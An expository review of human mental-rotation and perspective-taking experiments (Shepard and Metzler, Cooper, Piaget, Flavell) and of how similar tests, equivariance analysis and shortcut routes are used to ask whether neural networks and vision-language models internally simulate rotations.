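# Mental rotation and perspective-taking as tests of whether neural models simulate a changing world

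## The human experiments on mental rotation and perspective-taking

Mental rotation is the ability to work out how an object would look after being turned, or to tell that two views show the same object, without seeing the turn. Perspective-taking is the ability to work out how a scene looks from somewhere other than one's own position. Psychologists have studied both for decades because they bear on an old question about how people think. A person who correctly describes how a chair would look from behind may have rotated a mental representation of the chair, applied a rule, or remembered the back of a similar chair.

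Researchers now give versions of these tests to artificial neural networks to find out whether a network that answers correctly has a world model, meaning an internal representation of a scene from which it can derive unseen views or future states. Simulation here means reaching the answer by transforming an internal spatial representation to the changed state, often through intermediate states. A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without such a transformation, such as applying a learned rule or matching a feature. Most of the tests for models copy human experiments, whose designers were already worried about shortcuts.

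### Turning cube figures

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults pairs of line drawings and timed their answers. Each drawing depicted ten cubes joined face to face into a rigid arm with three right-angled elbows. Half a second after a tone, the pair appeared and a timer started. The participant pulled a right-hand lever if the two drawings showed the same three-dimensional shape and a left-hand lever if they did not. Each participant judged 1,600 pairs over eight to ten one-hour sessions.

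In half the pairs, the two objects had the same shape and differed only in orientation. The angle between the two views, called the angular disparity, ranged from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, usually rotated as well. No rotation can make such a pair match, just as turning a left glove can't make it fit a right hand. Shepard and Metzler chose these wrong alternatives, called mirror foils, on purpose. If the "different" pairs had included a figure with an extra bend, participants could have spotted the bend and answered without rotating anything. A figure and its mirror image have the same number of cubes and the same bends, so participants could not tell them apart this way.

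The time participants took to answer "same" correctly rose linearly with the angular disparity between the two objects. They averaged about one second when the objects had the same orientation and between four and six seconds at 180 degrees. They made mistakes 3.2 percent of the time, and tests for curvature found none in any of the eight participants' data. Shepard and Metzler estimated from the slope an average rotation rate of roughly 60 degrees a second. At that rate, a disparity of 120 degrees adds two seconds to the one second people need to look, compare and pull the lever, so the answer should come after about three seconds. A slower participant who took six seconds at 180 degrees spent about five of them on the rotation, a rate of 36 degrees a second.

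Half of the "same" pairs differed by a turn in the picture plane, like a photograph rotated on a table. The rest differed by a turn in depth, around a vertical axis. A turn in the picture plane leaves every line in the drawing the same length, whereas a turn in depth makes some arms look shorter and others longer and can change which faces are visible. If people had been comparing the flat drawings, turns in depth should have taken them longer. But when response time was plotted against angle, the lines for the two kinds of turn had nearly the same slope and starting point. This suggests that participants were working with something three-dimensional, and all eight reported afterwards that they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other.

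The "different" pairs have no such curve, because no rotation aligns a figure with its mirror image. Participants took 3.8 seconds on average to judge these pairs, nearly a second longer than for the "same" pairs. They typically said they had turned one end of an object to match the corresponding end of the other, then found that the free ends still did not match.

Participants might have spent part of each response time deciding which way to turn the object. To check this, Shepard and Metzler ran some blocks of trials in which participants knew the axis and direction of the turn in advance. Response times fell by no more than 20 percent and still rose linearly with the angle of rotation. Shepard and Metzler tentatively inferred that the rotation itself might take up about 80 percent of a typical response time.

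### Catching a rotation halfway

A straight line on a graph of response times is still fairly indirect evidence that mental rotation passes through intermediate orientations. It shows that going from orientation A to orientation C takes as long as going from A to B and then from B to C, as one would expect if the process passed through B, but nobody had observed it at B. Cooper (1976), in *Demonstration of a mental analog of an external rotation*, designed an experiment to test people at B.

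Cooper used flat, angular shapes. A participant saw one for two seconds, then a brief blackout, then an empty circle. The participant imagined the shape turning clockwise inside the circle at a comfortable pace. At some point a test shape appeared there, and the participant pressed one button if it was the original shape and another if it was the mirror image.

The method depended on knowing what orientation the imagined shape should have reached when the test shape appeared. All six participants had taken part in an earlier experiment, from which Cooper calculated a turning speed for each person and each shape. The average was about 1.7 milliseconds per degree, so a turn of 120 degrees took around a fifth of a second. That is nearly ten times the 60 degrees a second that Shepard and Metzler found for cube figures, so mental rotation has no single speed. On 144 of the 252 trials, Cooper showed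 the test shape in the orientation the imagined shape should just have reached. On the other 108, the test shape was 60, 120 or 180 degrees away from that orientation.

When the test shape appeared in the expected orientation, people answered about equally fast however far the imagined shape had turned. The average times for all twelve orientations were within 32 milliseconds of one another. When the shape appeared in an unexpected orientation, response time rose linearly with the mismatch, as it had in the earlier experiment, and at a similar rate of about 1.6 milliseconds per degree. People were fastest when the test shape matched the view that a real rotating object would have presented at that instant.

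The design rules out two other explanations. Participants who had seen these shapes many times might have learned some feature that separates a shape from its mirror image at any angle. That would explain the flat times for expected orientations, but times for unexpected ones would then have been equally flat. Participants might instead have switched between remembered views, since their earlier training had used only six orientations, 60 degrees apart. Cooper therefore showed the test shape halfway between those six on 36 of the expected trials, in orientations that participants had never seen, and they answered just as fast. To be ready for a view they have no stored copy of, people have to derive it somehow, so this result is better evidence for intermediate states than the linear curve is.

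Cooper cautioned that the imagined turn could still proceed in jumps of up to 30 degrees, which would be too small for this experiment to detect. The result requires only a series of internal states, each of which prepares the person for one particular view, and these states need not resemble the object.

### A paper test, and other ways to pass it

Timing people one by one is a slow way to compare many people. Vandenberg and Kuse (1978), in *Mental Rotations, a Group Test of Three-Dimensional Spatial Visualization*, turned Shepard and Metzler's figures into a pencil-and-paper test. Each item shows a target figure and four others, two of which show the target from another angle. People who took the test twice got similar scores (a correlation of 0.83). The scores correlated with other tests of spatial visualization and barely correlated with verbal ability.

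The paper version also made a shortcut possible again. *Ability and sex differences in spatial thinking* (Hegarty, 2017) points out that only half of its wrong alternatives are mirror foils. The others are structurally different objects, which a test-taker can sometimes reject at a glance. In one item, the target's two end arms are parallel while those of the wrong figures are perpendicular, and this difference holds from any angle.

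Hegarty asked 47 undergraduates to think aloud while solving half of the test and then to explain their methods. Nearly all (43) reported mental rotation, which appeared on about three quarters of the trials. But the students reported about two strategies each. Twenty counted cubes, 16 traced the figure as a series of directions ("three down, then four to the left"), and 13 ruled out alternatives by overall shape, for instance by checking whether the end arms were parallel. Nine imagined looking at the object from another viewpoint.

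People who reported using overall shape tended to score higher, whereas reported use of mental rotation showed no reliable relation to scores. The evidence on rotation is limited, because 43 of 47 people reported using it, which left only four for comparison. Still, some of the best scorers avoided the work of rotating. A high score on this test is therefore poor evidence that someone rotated a mental image on every item, and response times on mirror foils are better evidence of the process people used.

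### What another viewer sees

The best-known test of perspective-taking is older and was first used with children. Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, psychologists in Geneva, developed it as part of a long project on how children come to understand space. The project began in the mid-1930s and included thousands of interviews with children, according to the Centre Jean Piaget's (2024) page on *La représentation de l'espace chez l'enfant*. In the version that Piaget (1955) describes in *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, the child sits before a model of three mountains, about a metre square, while a small doll moves to different positions around it. The child has to work out what the doll would see from each position.

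The encyclopedia entry *Three Mountain Task* lists several ways to answer: rebuilding the scene as the doll would see it, picking the doll's view from a set of pictures, or starting from a picture and finding where the doll must stand. Some children of about four gave their own view whichever way the doll faced. Piaget called this egocentrism, and such an answer is called an egocentric error. A model given an image makes the equivalent error when it answers from the camera's position but the question is about someone else's.

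Piaget's task makes several demands at once, and young children did better when asked simpler questions. In *Effects of Three Experimental Conditions on Preschool Children's Ability to Coordinate Visual Perspectives* (1983), sixty children aged three to five did the mountain task and two easier ones. In one of the easier tasks they said which objects a doll could see, and in the other they picked a picture of those objects. At every age, significantly more children succeeded on the easier tasks. They did about equally well with and without pictures, so choosing among pictures cannot be the only difficulty in the mountain task.

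Developmental psychologists, above all John Flavell and colleagues, drew a similar distinction between two levels of perspective-taking. Level 1 is judging whether another viewer can see something, and Level 2 is judging how it looks, or on which side it lies, from that viewer's position. A child who knows that a cat is hidden from someone behind a wall has managed Level 1. The classic Level 2 test lays a picture of a turtle flat on a table between a child and an adult. Moll and Meltzoff (2011) recount in *How does it look?* that children under four or five did not grasp that the adult saw the turtle upside down when they saw it the right way up.

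The exact age depends on the task. Moll and Meltzoff tested 36-month-old children with colour filters and found that they knew how an object looked to an adult who saw it through a filter. A filter changes an object's colour but not its orientation, so the children had nothing to rotate mentally, which shows that not all Level 2 problems require rotation.

For adults neither level is hard, and the interesting measure is again time. Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013), in *Similarities and differences in visual and spatial perspective-taking processes*, showed students pictures of a human figure seated in a room with a numeral on a block nearby. The figure faced the same way as the viewer or was turned by 60, 120 or 180 degrees, which is angular disparity again, this time between two viewers of a scene. Each of 64 students answered one of four kinds of question:

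| Question about the figure | Level | Did answers slow steadily with angle? |
|---|---|---|
| Can he see the numeral? | 1 | No |
| Is the numeral in front of him or behind him? | 1 | No |
| Which numeral does he see? | 2 | Yes |
| Is the numeral on his left or his right? | 2 | Yes |

Flavell's levels concern only what people see. Surtees and colleagues extended them to front and behind (Level 1) and left and right (Level 2), because children master the first pair much earlier than the second. The third question is a fair test because a 6 looks like a 9 from the other side of the room. The pattern held in a second experiment, in which 32 students each answered questions at both levels. Angle had some effect on the Level 1 answers there, but difficulty did not rise steadily with angle, and people did best at 60 and 120 degrees.

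Researchers usually infer that people answer Level 2 questions by imagining themselves rotated into the other person's position. Surtees and colleagues call this a good working hypothesis for judgments of how a numeral looks to that person, though mentally rotating the numeral itself might produce the same slope. They find the case stronger for left-right judgments, because earlier research had shown that the participant's own posture affects the answer.

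In Level 1 perspective-taking, people seem to follow the figure's line of sight to the object. Part of the evidence comes from an earlier doll experiment that Surtees and colleagues review. People took longer to judge visibility when the object was farther from the doll, but they did not slow steadily as the doll's angle to the viewer grew. In Surtees and colleagues' own first experiment, however, distance slowed all four kinds of answer, so the distance effect may partly reflect the effort of connecting two things that lie far apart. The lack of a steady slowdown with angle is the firmer result.

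Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since adapted this design for models in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, calling it the Rotating Figure Task. They also adapted the director task, in which a listener has to take into account what a speaker cannot see.

### Pictures or descriptions

Almost as soon as the first results came out, psychologists disagreed about what people are rotating when they do mental rotation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery*, many psychologists of the time still held that thought depends entirely on language, and the rotation results seemed to refute this view. The results were also hard to reconcile with the new idea of the mind as a digital computer, because they suggested analog representations, which pass through intermediate values as the object they represent would.

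The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn defended a picture-like account of mental imagery, in which each part of an image stands for a part of the object and distances within the image stand for distances on the object. On this account, the representation is laid out in space, or works as if it were, so turning it takes it through the intermediate orientations, though nobody thinks it is a literal picture in the head. The paper *Motor Processes in Mental Rotation* names two prominent results that fit this account: objects in images appear to move along continuous paths, and imagery uses mechanisms that also serve vision.

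Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, argued that the mind can do all this with descriptions, which list an object's parts and their relations much as a set of sentences would. In his account, the response times come from tacit knowledge, which people have without being able to state it. People know that a real object takes longer to turn farther and passes through the positions in between. When asked to imagine a turn, they recreate what they would see if it happened, including how long it would take, so the response times need not be evidence of how the mind stores a shape.

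Cooper's experiment is open to this reply because the instructions told participants to imagine a rotation. Shepard and Metzler's is less open to it, because they asked for speed and accuracy, and it is not obvious why people in a hurry would imagine a slow rotation if they could compare two descriptions directly. On the other hand, participants took as long for rotations in depth as for rotations in the picture plane, which does not fit a flat mental picture. That result requires some three-dimensional model of the object, which a description could also provide.

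Later evidence is mixed. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reviews eye-tracking evidence suggesting that people take in cube figures piece by piece, as they would to compile a description. It also cites an experiment in which complicated polygons took no longer to rotate than simple ones, which is easier to explain if the whole shape turns at once. Khazoum and colleagues consider the question unsettled. In their own virtual-reality experiment, participants could turn one object with a thumbstick, and mostly did so in a single large jump. Response times alone may never settle the question, because updating a description in small steps would also take longer for a larger turn.

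### Terms for neural models

Researchers can look inside a neural network as well as time and score its answers, and studies that do so often use three terms. A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Many encoders cut the image into small patches and produce a vector for each. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, typically by passing the vectors from a vision encoder to a language model along with the words of the question. Both kinds of network work in layers, each of which computes new vectors from those of the layer before. A hidden state is the vector that a network holds at a given layer while it processes an input. If a network does turn an object internally, its hidden states would have to represent the turned object in some form.

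## What simulation predicts and which shortcuts give the same answers

A network's representation is equivariant if turning the object in a picture changes the vectors in a corresponding, predictable way, and invariant if turning the object leaves them unchanged. A network needs something like equivariance to rotate an object internally, but with invariance it can match two views of an object without rotating anything. Both properties can lead to correct answers on the same test, so a high score does not show which one a network relies on.

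### Equivariance and invariance

Write x for the input, g for a turn, and f for the part of the network that encodes an image as vectors. Then f is equivariant if, for every turn g,

f(g·x) = ρ(g)f(x)

On the left side of the equation, the object turns first and the network encodes the result. On the right, the network encodes the unturned object, and ρ(g) then changes the vectors. Equivariance means that both orders give the same vectors. If ρ(g) is the identity, which changes nothing, the equation becomes f(g·x) = f(x). *EquiVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, defines invariance as this special case.

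When a moving body turns, its velocity turns with it but its speed stays the same, so velocity is equivariant and speed is invariant. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, point out that ordinary networks are not automatically equivariant. Many use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating the vector (1, 1) by 180 degrees gives (−1, −1), which ReLU changes to (0, 0). Applying ReLU first leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and rotating it then gives (−1, −1). The results differ, so ReLU is not equivariant.

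The operations ρ(g) must also combine in the same way as the turns they represent, so turning the code by 90 degrees once must give the same result as turning it by 10 degrees nine times. An equivariant representation therefore allows both stepwise rotation and a single jump, but the network may never use either.

Mirror foils involve reflection, and Lippmann and Hamprecht distinguish the group of rotations from the larger group that also contains reflections. A code invariant to the larger group assigns the same vector to a target, its rotated version and its mirror image, so later layers cannot tell them apart.

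Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions. *GSF-χ* (2026) contains a short proof that a network cannot tell these versions apart if its encoder gives the same output for a molecule and its mirror image. Suppose the correct answer is y for a molecule and −y for its mirror image. The network must make the same prediction c for both, so its average squared error is ((c − y)² + (c + y)²)/2 = c² + y². This error is never less than y², and the network minimizes it by predicting zero every time. If the network has to choose between "left-handed" and "right-handed", it gets exactly one of each pair right.

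*Chi-Geometry* (2025) reports the same limit in practice. Two reflection-invariant networks classified handedness no better than chance. One of them had scored above chance in an earlier study, so the data in that study must have contained some other clue to handedness. A third network, without built-in reflection invariance, also did no better than chance, which shows that a network able to represent handedness in principle may fail to learn it.

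Mirror foils block every shortcut that uses only features an object shares with its mirror image. A model could still tell the two apart without simulating rotation if its representation of an object changes under reflection but not under rotation.

### A lookup table for cube figures

Such a code is easy to build for cube figures. Khazoum and colleagues describe each figure as a string of steps from one cube to the next. Take a simplified figure of seven cubes, RRUUFF: two steps right, two up and two forward, away from the viewer. Always start reading at the free end of the lower arm. A quarter turn about the vertical axis, anticlockwise as seen from above, changes R to F, F to L (left), L to B (back, towards the viewer) and B to R. Up stays up, so RRUUFF becomes FFUULL. Swapping left and right in the original gives the mirror image, LLUUFF. Repeating the quarter turn produces all the strings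 for both:

| Turn | Figure | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | RRUUFF | LLUUFF |
| 90° | FFUULL | BBUULL |
| 180° | LLUUBB | RRUUBB |
| 270° | BBUURR | FFUURR |

No string appears in both columns, so a network that had stored these eight strings could answer every quarter-turn item by looking up the string, without rotating anything.

It could even do without the table. In the middle column, the upper arm always points one place further along the cycle R, F, L, B than the lower arm, and in the right-hand column it always points one place back. Turning the figure never changes this relation, but reflecting it always reverses it.

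Including turns about other axes only makes the table longer. There are 48 strings of this kind, because the first arm can point in six directions, the second in four and the third in two. Half belong to the figure and half to its mirror image, whichever end you start reading from.

Shepard and Metzler's real figures have ten cubes and an extra elbow. Khazoum and colleagues also start each string at the cube nearest the viewer, and a different cube may be nearest after the figure turns. Each figure still has only four strings, one for each quarter turn. The next section describes a network that passed the test by comparing such strings, without rotating anything.

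A network that uses a lookup table still has to work out a three-dimensional arrangement from a flat picture to write the string, and some networks fail at that. A plain table also has no entries for figures that were not in training, so experimenters can detect one by testing the network on such figures.

### Six routes and their predictions

Lookup is one of at least six ways to answer a rotation or perspective question. In a stepwise transformation, the network turns its representation through intermediate orientations. In a one-step transformation, it goes straight to the final orientation. In view-matching, it compares the new view with views it has encoded and picks the most similar. The other two ways apply mainly to perspective-taking. One is to use a rule such as "swap left and right if the person faces the camera", and the other is the egocentric default, in which the network answers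 with the camera's view.

| Route | Accuracy by angle | Computation by angle | Untrained angles and shapes | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise transformation | High, perhaps slipping slightly as small errors add up | Rises | Succeeds if the network can encode the shape | Pass through intermediate orientations |
| One-step transformation | Level | Constant | Succeeds on new shapes, and on new angles if the operation covers them | Go from the first view to the turned one |
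| Lookup | Level for stored cases | Constant | Fails on cases outside the table | Identify the shape or its handedness, with no turned view |
| View-matching | Falls as the views grow less alike, sometimes below chance | Constant | Succeeds only near familiar views | Record similarity to earlier views |
| "Swap left and right" | High near 0° and 180°, low between | Constant | Works for new objects, fails at intermediate angles | Hold a left-right label that flips |
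| Egocentric default | High near 0°, then well below chance | Constant | Makes the same error everywhere | Hold the camera's view only |

The table's predictions are idealised, and a real network may mix routes, as Hegarty's students did, but they show which measurements are worth making. A one-step transformation and lookup both give flat accuracy curves on familiar items. Testing new shapes or examining hidden states can distinguish them, because only the transformation produces a representation of the turned object.

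The last two routes can be recognised by their errors. When a person seen from above faces the right-hand edge of the picture, their left side is towards the top. An object on the viewer's left could then be on either side of the person, so neither keeping nor swapping the label helps. Prunty and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which symbol a figure in the picture would see. It was right 45 percent of the time at disparities below 45 degrees, about 30 percent between 45 and 135 degrees, and 57 percent above that. They think the model was probably applying a mirroring rule, such as reading every 6 as a 9, that works only when the two viewers face each other.

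A model's wrong answers are better evidence of the egocentric default than its score. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports testing 103 models on what string of characters a monkey in the scene would see. About 76 percent of all answers repeated the string as the camera showed it. Errors from guessing, or from a slightly wrong transformation, would have been more varied.

### Why response times do not carry over

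The best-known evidence for mental rotation in humans is that people take longer to compare two figures when the angle between them is larger. Most networks cannot reproduce this pattern. In a forward pass, which is one run from input to output, the input goes once through each of a fixed number of layers. The amount of arithmetic depends on the size of the input and not on what the picture shows, so a pair of figures 160 degrees apart takes as long as a pair 20 degrees apart. A flat response time is therefore not evidence against rotation in such a network.

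Fixed depth limits how many steps a network can take in a row, but not the angle it can turn an object, because each step could be large. A network could also make a small turn in a few layers and pass the result unchanged through the rest. This would take as long as a large turn, but the turned object would appear in an earlier layer. Khazoum and colleagues cite a model of three-dimensional vision by Bonnen and colleagues in which human response time correlates with the layer where the solution appears. Other counterparts of response time are the number of passes through a loop, in networks that have one, and the length of a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. Each new word needs another forward pass. But a long chain of thought may simply reflect a hard question, so its length is weaker evidence than the layer or the number of passes through a loop.

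Researchers sometimes use falling accuracy instead. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) showed people and vision-language models pairs of letter-like shapes that were either the same or mirror-reversed. As the angle of rotation grew, people slowed down and their accuracy fell modestly, while the models' accuracy fell steeply, especially beyond 75 degrees. Up to 90 degrees, the models' accuracy was lowest where people took longest, with a correlation of −0.88. Budny and colleagues conclude that the models can work in successive steps only in words, not on an image.

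The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. Human response time rises with angle, so it will correlate with the accuracy of any method that gets worse as the angle grows. Response time and accuracy also measure different things. People who take longer but still answer correctly are completing the process, whereas falling accuracy shows a process that fails more often. Both view-matching and a stepwise rotation that ran out of layers would fail at large angles.

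Budny and colleagues have stronger evidence from an intervention. When they gave a model tools for cropping and rotating images, its accuracy on the rotation task became nearly perfect. This shows that the model can compare two shapes once they are lined up. It is less clear whether the model lacked serial processing in particular, because an image tool can rotate a picture by any angle in a single operation.

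### Testing the inference on infants and children

Psychologists face the same problem with infants, who cannot explain their answers or press a button on request. In a common experiment, infants watch a cube figure turn back and forth through 240 degrees. They then see either the same figure or its mirror image turn through the remaining 120 degrees. Infants who look longer at one than at the other can evidently tell them apart, and researchers have interpreted this ability as evidence of mental rotation in infants as young as three months.

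In *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models*, Aubret and Triesch (2025) asked whether a network that never rotates anything would behave the same way. They trained it on about 219,000 real videos in which the camera circles an object, to give similar vectors to views close together in time. They simulated the infant experiment with five cube figures and their mirror images. They scored a test object's familiarity by the similarity of the best-matching pair of views, one from the first film and one from the test.

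With this rule, the network usually rated the original figure as more familiar than its mirror image when the gap between the two ranges of views was about 20 degrees or less. Most of the infant studies used gaps this small. The views at the edges of the two films are then nearly the same, so matching them is enough. Averaging the similarity over all pairs of views did not work, so the explanation depends on infants comparing the closest views. Even comparing raw pixels produced a similar trend.

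Beyond 20 degrees, the mirror image came out as more familiar than the original. This may explain why nine-month-olds looked longer at the mirror image when the gap was 1 degree but longer at the original when it was 54 degrees. The experimenters supposed that the infants had switched from preferring new things to preferring familiar ones. According to Aubret and Triesch, the infants may have preferred novelty throughout, since at 54 degrees the turned original may look less familiar than its mirror image.

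In another kind of experiment, a turntable rotates an object hidden under a lid. At 14 to 16 months, children look longer when the object reappears in the wrong orientation. Aubret and Triesch trained the same kind of network to estimate the turn between two views and compared its estimate with the true turn. For common objects, it identified the correct orientation nearly every time, though less reliably near 0 and 180 degrees. It did this without predicting how the turned object should look. A child could likewise notice that the turn was wrong without imagining the right view.

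Both strategies failed at larger angles in harder versions of the tasks. When Aubret and Triesch replaced the films with single views, as in adult experiments, view-matching worked only below about 50 degrees. Its accuracy fell almost linearly with angle (a correlation of −0.96) although nothing in the network rotates, so a linear decline in accuracy can come from view-matching alone. In the turntable task with cube figures and mirror foils, the network failed beyond about 10 degrees.

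Aubret and Triesch argue that the infant experiments do not require mental rotation, which leaves open whether infants have it. For future studies, they recommend cube figures and gaps of more than 20 degrees. They also suggest that adults probably need mental rotation to do the adult task. This is less well supported, because other shortcuts could work even though two failed. For example, a solver that reads cube figures as strings would pass the adult task without rotating anything. Their network also probably had more practice with objects than a young child gets, and it trained mainly on turns about a vertical axis.

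### Anderson's argument that formats can mimic each other

Even perfect data on response times and errors might not show what kind of representation produced them. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone can never decide whether the mind stores images as pictures or as descriptions. A theory can't predict behaviour from a format without also specifying the processes that work on it, and changing those processes can keep the predictions the same when the format changes.

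The proof is short. In the first theory, a process T transforms one internal representation into another. Suppose a rule c converts every representation in the first theory's format into one in a second format, without merging any two, so that c⁻¹ can convert it back. The second theory can then use the process

T* = c∘T∘c⁻¹

which converts a representation back to the first format, transforms it there and converts the result again. Every state in the first theory now has a counterpart in the second. If the two theories also encode stimuli and produce responses in corresponding ways, their answers are identical. If each step takes as long as its counterpart, so are their response times.

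Anderson's example is deciding whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. In a picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. In a description theory, the mind stores a list of the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles between them, along with one number for the letter's orientation, and changes that number in small steps. With steps of 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes twelve steps in both theories, so they predict the same response time.

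The formula also implies that T*(c(I)) = c(T(I)) for any representation I, which is the equivariance equation in different notation. A description can be as equivariant as a picture, so equivariance in a network does not show that the network holds anything like an image.

Kosslyn and James Pomerantz objected that if people rotated objects by changing a mental description, a half-turn should be especially easy because it only requires swapping right for left, while a 45-degree turn requires more complicated changes. But people take longer to turn an object 180 degrees than 45. Anderson replied that the picture theory does no better by itself, because a computer can turn a grid by 180 degrees in as many operations as by 10. Both theories have to add the assumption that rotation is gradual. Prunty and colleagues found that o4-mini, unlike people, shows something close to the easy half-turn.

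Anderson answered two other objections. The first is that T* looks clumsy because it converts back and forth at every step. Anderson replied that the formula proves only that some mimicking process exists, and that a simpler one often gives the same results, as in the letter example. The second is that the picture theory predicted the rotation results, while the description theory was adjusted to fit them afterwards. Anderson replied that the prediction had always depended on assumptions about processes, so its success supports the format and those assumptions together, not the format alone.

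Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. Among the fallacies Hayes-Roth alleged is the assumption that an invertible rule connects the states of rival theories. This assumption can fail. If a picture keeps the exact length of a line and a description records only "long", no rule can recover the length from the description, and the two theories will differ on tasks that need it. Hayes-Roth also argued that differences in representation can produce qualitative differences in performance, and that picture-like theories appear to have such differences. Anderson's result is therefore safest for formats that keep the same information.

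Anderson's argument still leaves ways to test whether a neural model simulates. The mimicking theory goes through a matching series of states, so a description updated step by step would still count as simulation. Lookup has no such series, and behavioural tests can detect it because it fails on cases outside its table. Anderson accepted that only decisive physiological evidence could settle what behaviour could not, but thought it unlikely that anyone would obtain it from a brain. In an artificial network, researchers can record every hidden state, though they still have to work out what the states represent.

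### A new view or a future state

Even a network that did rotate its representations might be unable to predict events. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, separate two abilities of a world model. The first, world reconstruction, is deriving an unseen view of a scene from views already given. Writing o(φ) for what an observer sees from viewpoint φ, they express it as the probability

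p(o(φₙ₊₁) | o(φ₁), …, o(φₙ))

that is, how likely each possible new view is, given n earlier ones. All the views show the same state of the world. The other ability, world simulation, is predicting what will be seen next after a series of observations o and actions a:

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

Here t stands for time, and the world itself may change between observations. When someone knocks over a glass of water, working out how the table looks from the other side is reconstruction, and working out where the water will run is world simulation. Wu and colleagues use "simulation" to mean a kind of prediction, but in the previous section it means a way of reaching an answer. A model that finds a new view by rotating its representation step by step is simulating in the second sense, even if it predicts no event.

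Wu and colleagues place mental rotation under reconstruction, and perspective-taking belongs there too. In Piaget's task, the mountains stay still while the doll moves around them. In mental rotation, the cube figure turns but keeps its shape, and moving the camera around it would give the same view. Both tasks require geometry but no knowledge of forces, materials or other causes of change.

The turntable experiment comes closest to testing world simulation, because the object really moves while it is out of sight. But the apparatus shows how far the object has turned, so only the final view is left to work out. To test world simulation, a task must require the model to predict the change itself. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, for example, the model has to predict which hole a ball will enter after bouncing off several walls.

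## A neural network built to rotate its own representations

Khazoum and colleagues built a network in which rotation is a separate operation that they can count or switch off. The network correctly sorts 96.1 percent of pairs of unfamiliar cube figures into "same" and "mirror image", while a version without rotation gets 97.0 percent right. They wanted the network to explain how people do the task, and they based its design on an experiment in which people could turn the figures by hand.

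### Turning cube figures with a thumbstick

Nineteen people wearing virtual-reality headsets judged whether pairs of ten-cube figures, like Shepard and Metzler's, were the same or mirror images. In half the trials, one figure was a mirror image of the other. Both figures stood upright and differed by a turn of 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees about the vertical axis. In one version of the task, participants could only look, while in the other they could turn the right-hand figure with a thumbstick, though they did not have to line the figures up before answering. The figure vanished while it turned, so participants could not watch it and stop when it looked right. A ball moving around a ring showed how far it had turned.

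Khazoum and colleagues excluded four of the 19 participants because they were unusually slow even when both figures had the same orientation. Accuracy was 91.1 percent without the thumbstick and 95.3 percent with it. Response times rose with angle in both versions, except that people with the thumbstick took hardly any longer at 180 degrees than at 120.

People averaged 1.05 turns per trial, and fewer than two even at 180 degrees. They typically stopped with the figures within 45 degrees of each other. In trials where they turned the figure, they waited about 1.75 seconds before the first turn and answered about a second after the last one, whatever the angle between the figures. Only the time spent turning increased with the angle.

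People waited equally long before small and large turns, which suggests that they worked out roughly how far to turn without mentally rotating the figure. If they had rotated it mentally first and then used the thumbstick to check the result, they should have waited longer before larger turns. They also aligned the figures only loosely, which suggests that they then compared something coarser than two pictures, such as descriptions that stay the same over a range of angles.

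Khazoum and colleagues also question the idea that people rotate objects smoothly at a constant speed. Some correct answers at large angles were almost as fast as the fastest ones at small angles, both in this experiment and in an older public dataset. In the older data, individual participants' response times varied this much, so the spread does not just reflect differences between fast and slow people. Khazoum and colleagues conclude that people can jump to a new orientation.

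The fast answers are fairly weak evidence for jumps, because a quick guess is right half the time. The thumbstick record is better evidence, but it shows manual rather than mental rotation. To connect the two, Khazoum and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which response times rose with angle in similar ways for both, and moving a hand in the opposite direction interfered with mental rotation.

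One of their results fits gradual rotation better. Without the thumbstick, people were slower at 180 degrees than at 120, but the difference disappeared when they used it. If the thumbstick replaced a mental turn, larger mental turns probably take longer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a single fixed speed than against gradual rotation. It also doesn't contradict Cooper's result, because Cooper's participants were told to imagine a steady turn, and people may be able to do both.

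### Three parts and a loop

The first part of the network is an encoder, which Khazoum and colleagues took from an existing design. It converts one flat image into a three-dimensional grid of 32 × 32 × 32 cells with 64 numbers in each, or about two million numbers in all. A program rotates the grid using ordinary geometry, moving each cell's contents to their rotated position and interpolating where that position falls between cells.

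Khazoum and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of images of the same object from different angles. The encoder made a grid from each image, the program rotated each grid to the other image's angle, and a decoder drew a picture from each rotated grid. Training reduced the difference between each picture and the real image from that angle. The pictures can match the real images only if rotating the grid has the same effect as rotating the object, so training pushes the encoder towards equivariance. The encoder learns to produce a grid that can be rotated, but its designers supplied the rotation operation.

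The second part is a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use. It reads the grid and writes the figure as a string of nine letters, one for each step from cube to cube, in the notation of the previous section. Khazoum and colleagues trained it on about 200,000 grids with the correct strings. They divided the full circle into four quadrants of 90 degrees and gave each figure one string per quadrant. If S(φ) is the string for a figure at angle φ, and g is the exchange of letters that a quarter turn requires, then

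S(φ + k·90°) = gᵏS(φ)

for any number k of quarter turns. The string is thus invariant within a quadrant and equivariant between quadrants. Khazoum and colleagues chose this code because their participants had seemed indifferent to misalignments of up to 45 degrees.

The third part, a small decision network, compares the two strings. It has five possible outputs: "same", "mirror", "one quadrant clockwise", "one quadrant anticlockwise" and "two quadrants apart". It was trained only to sort pairs into these five classes, without any rotation. In the assembled model, the last three outputs become instructions to turn the second figure's grid by 90 or 180 degrees. The transformer then reads the turned grid, and the decision network compares the strings again.

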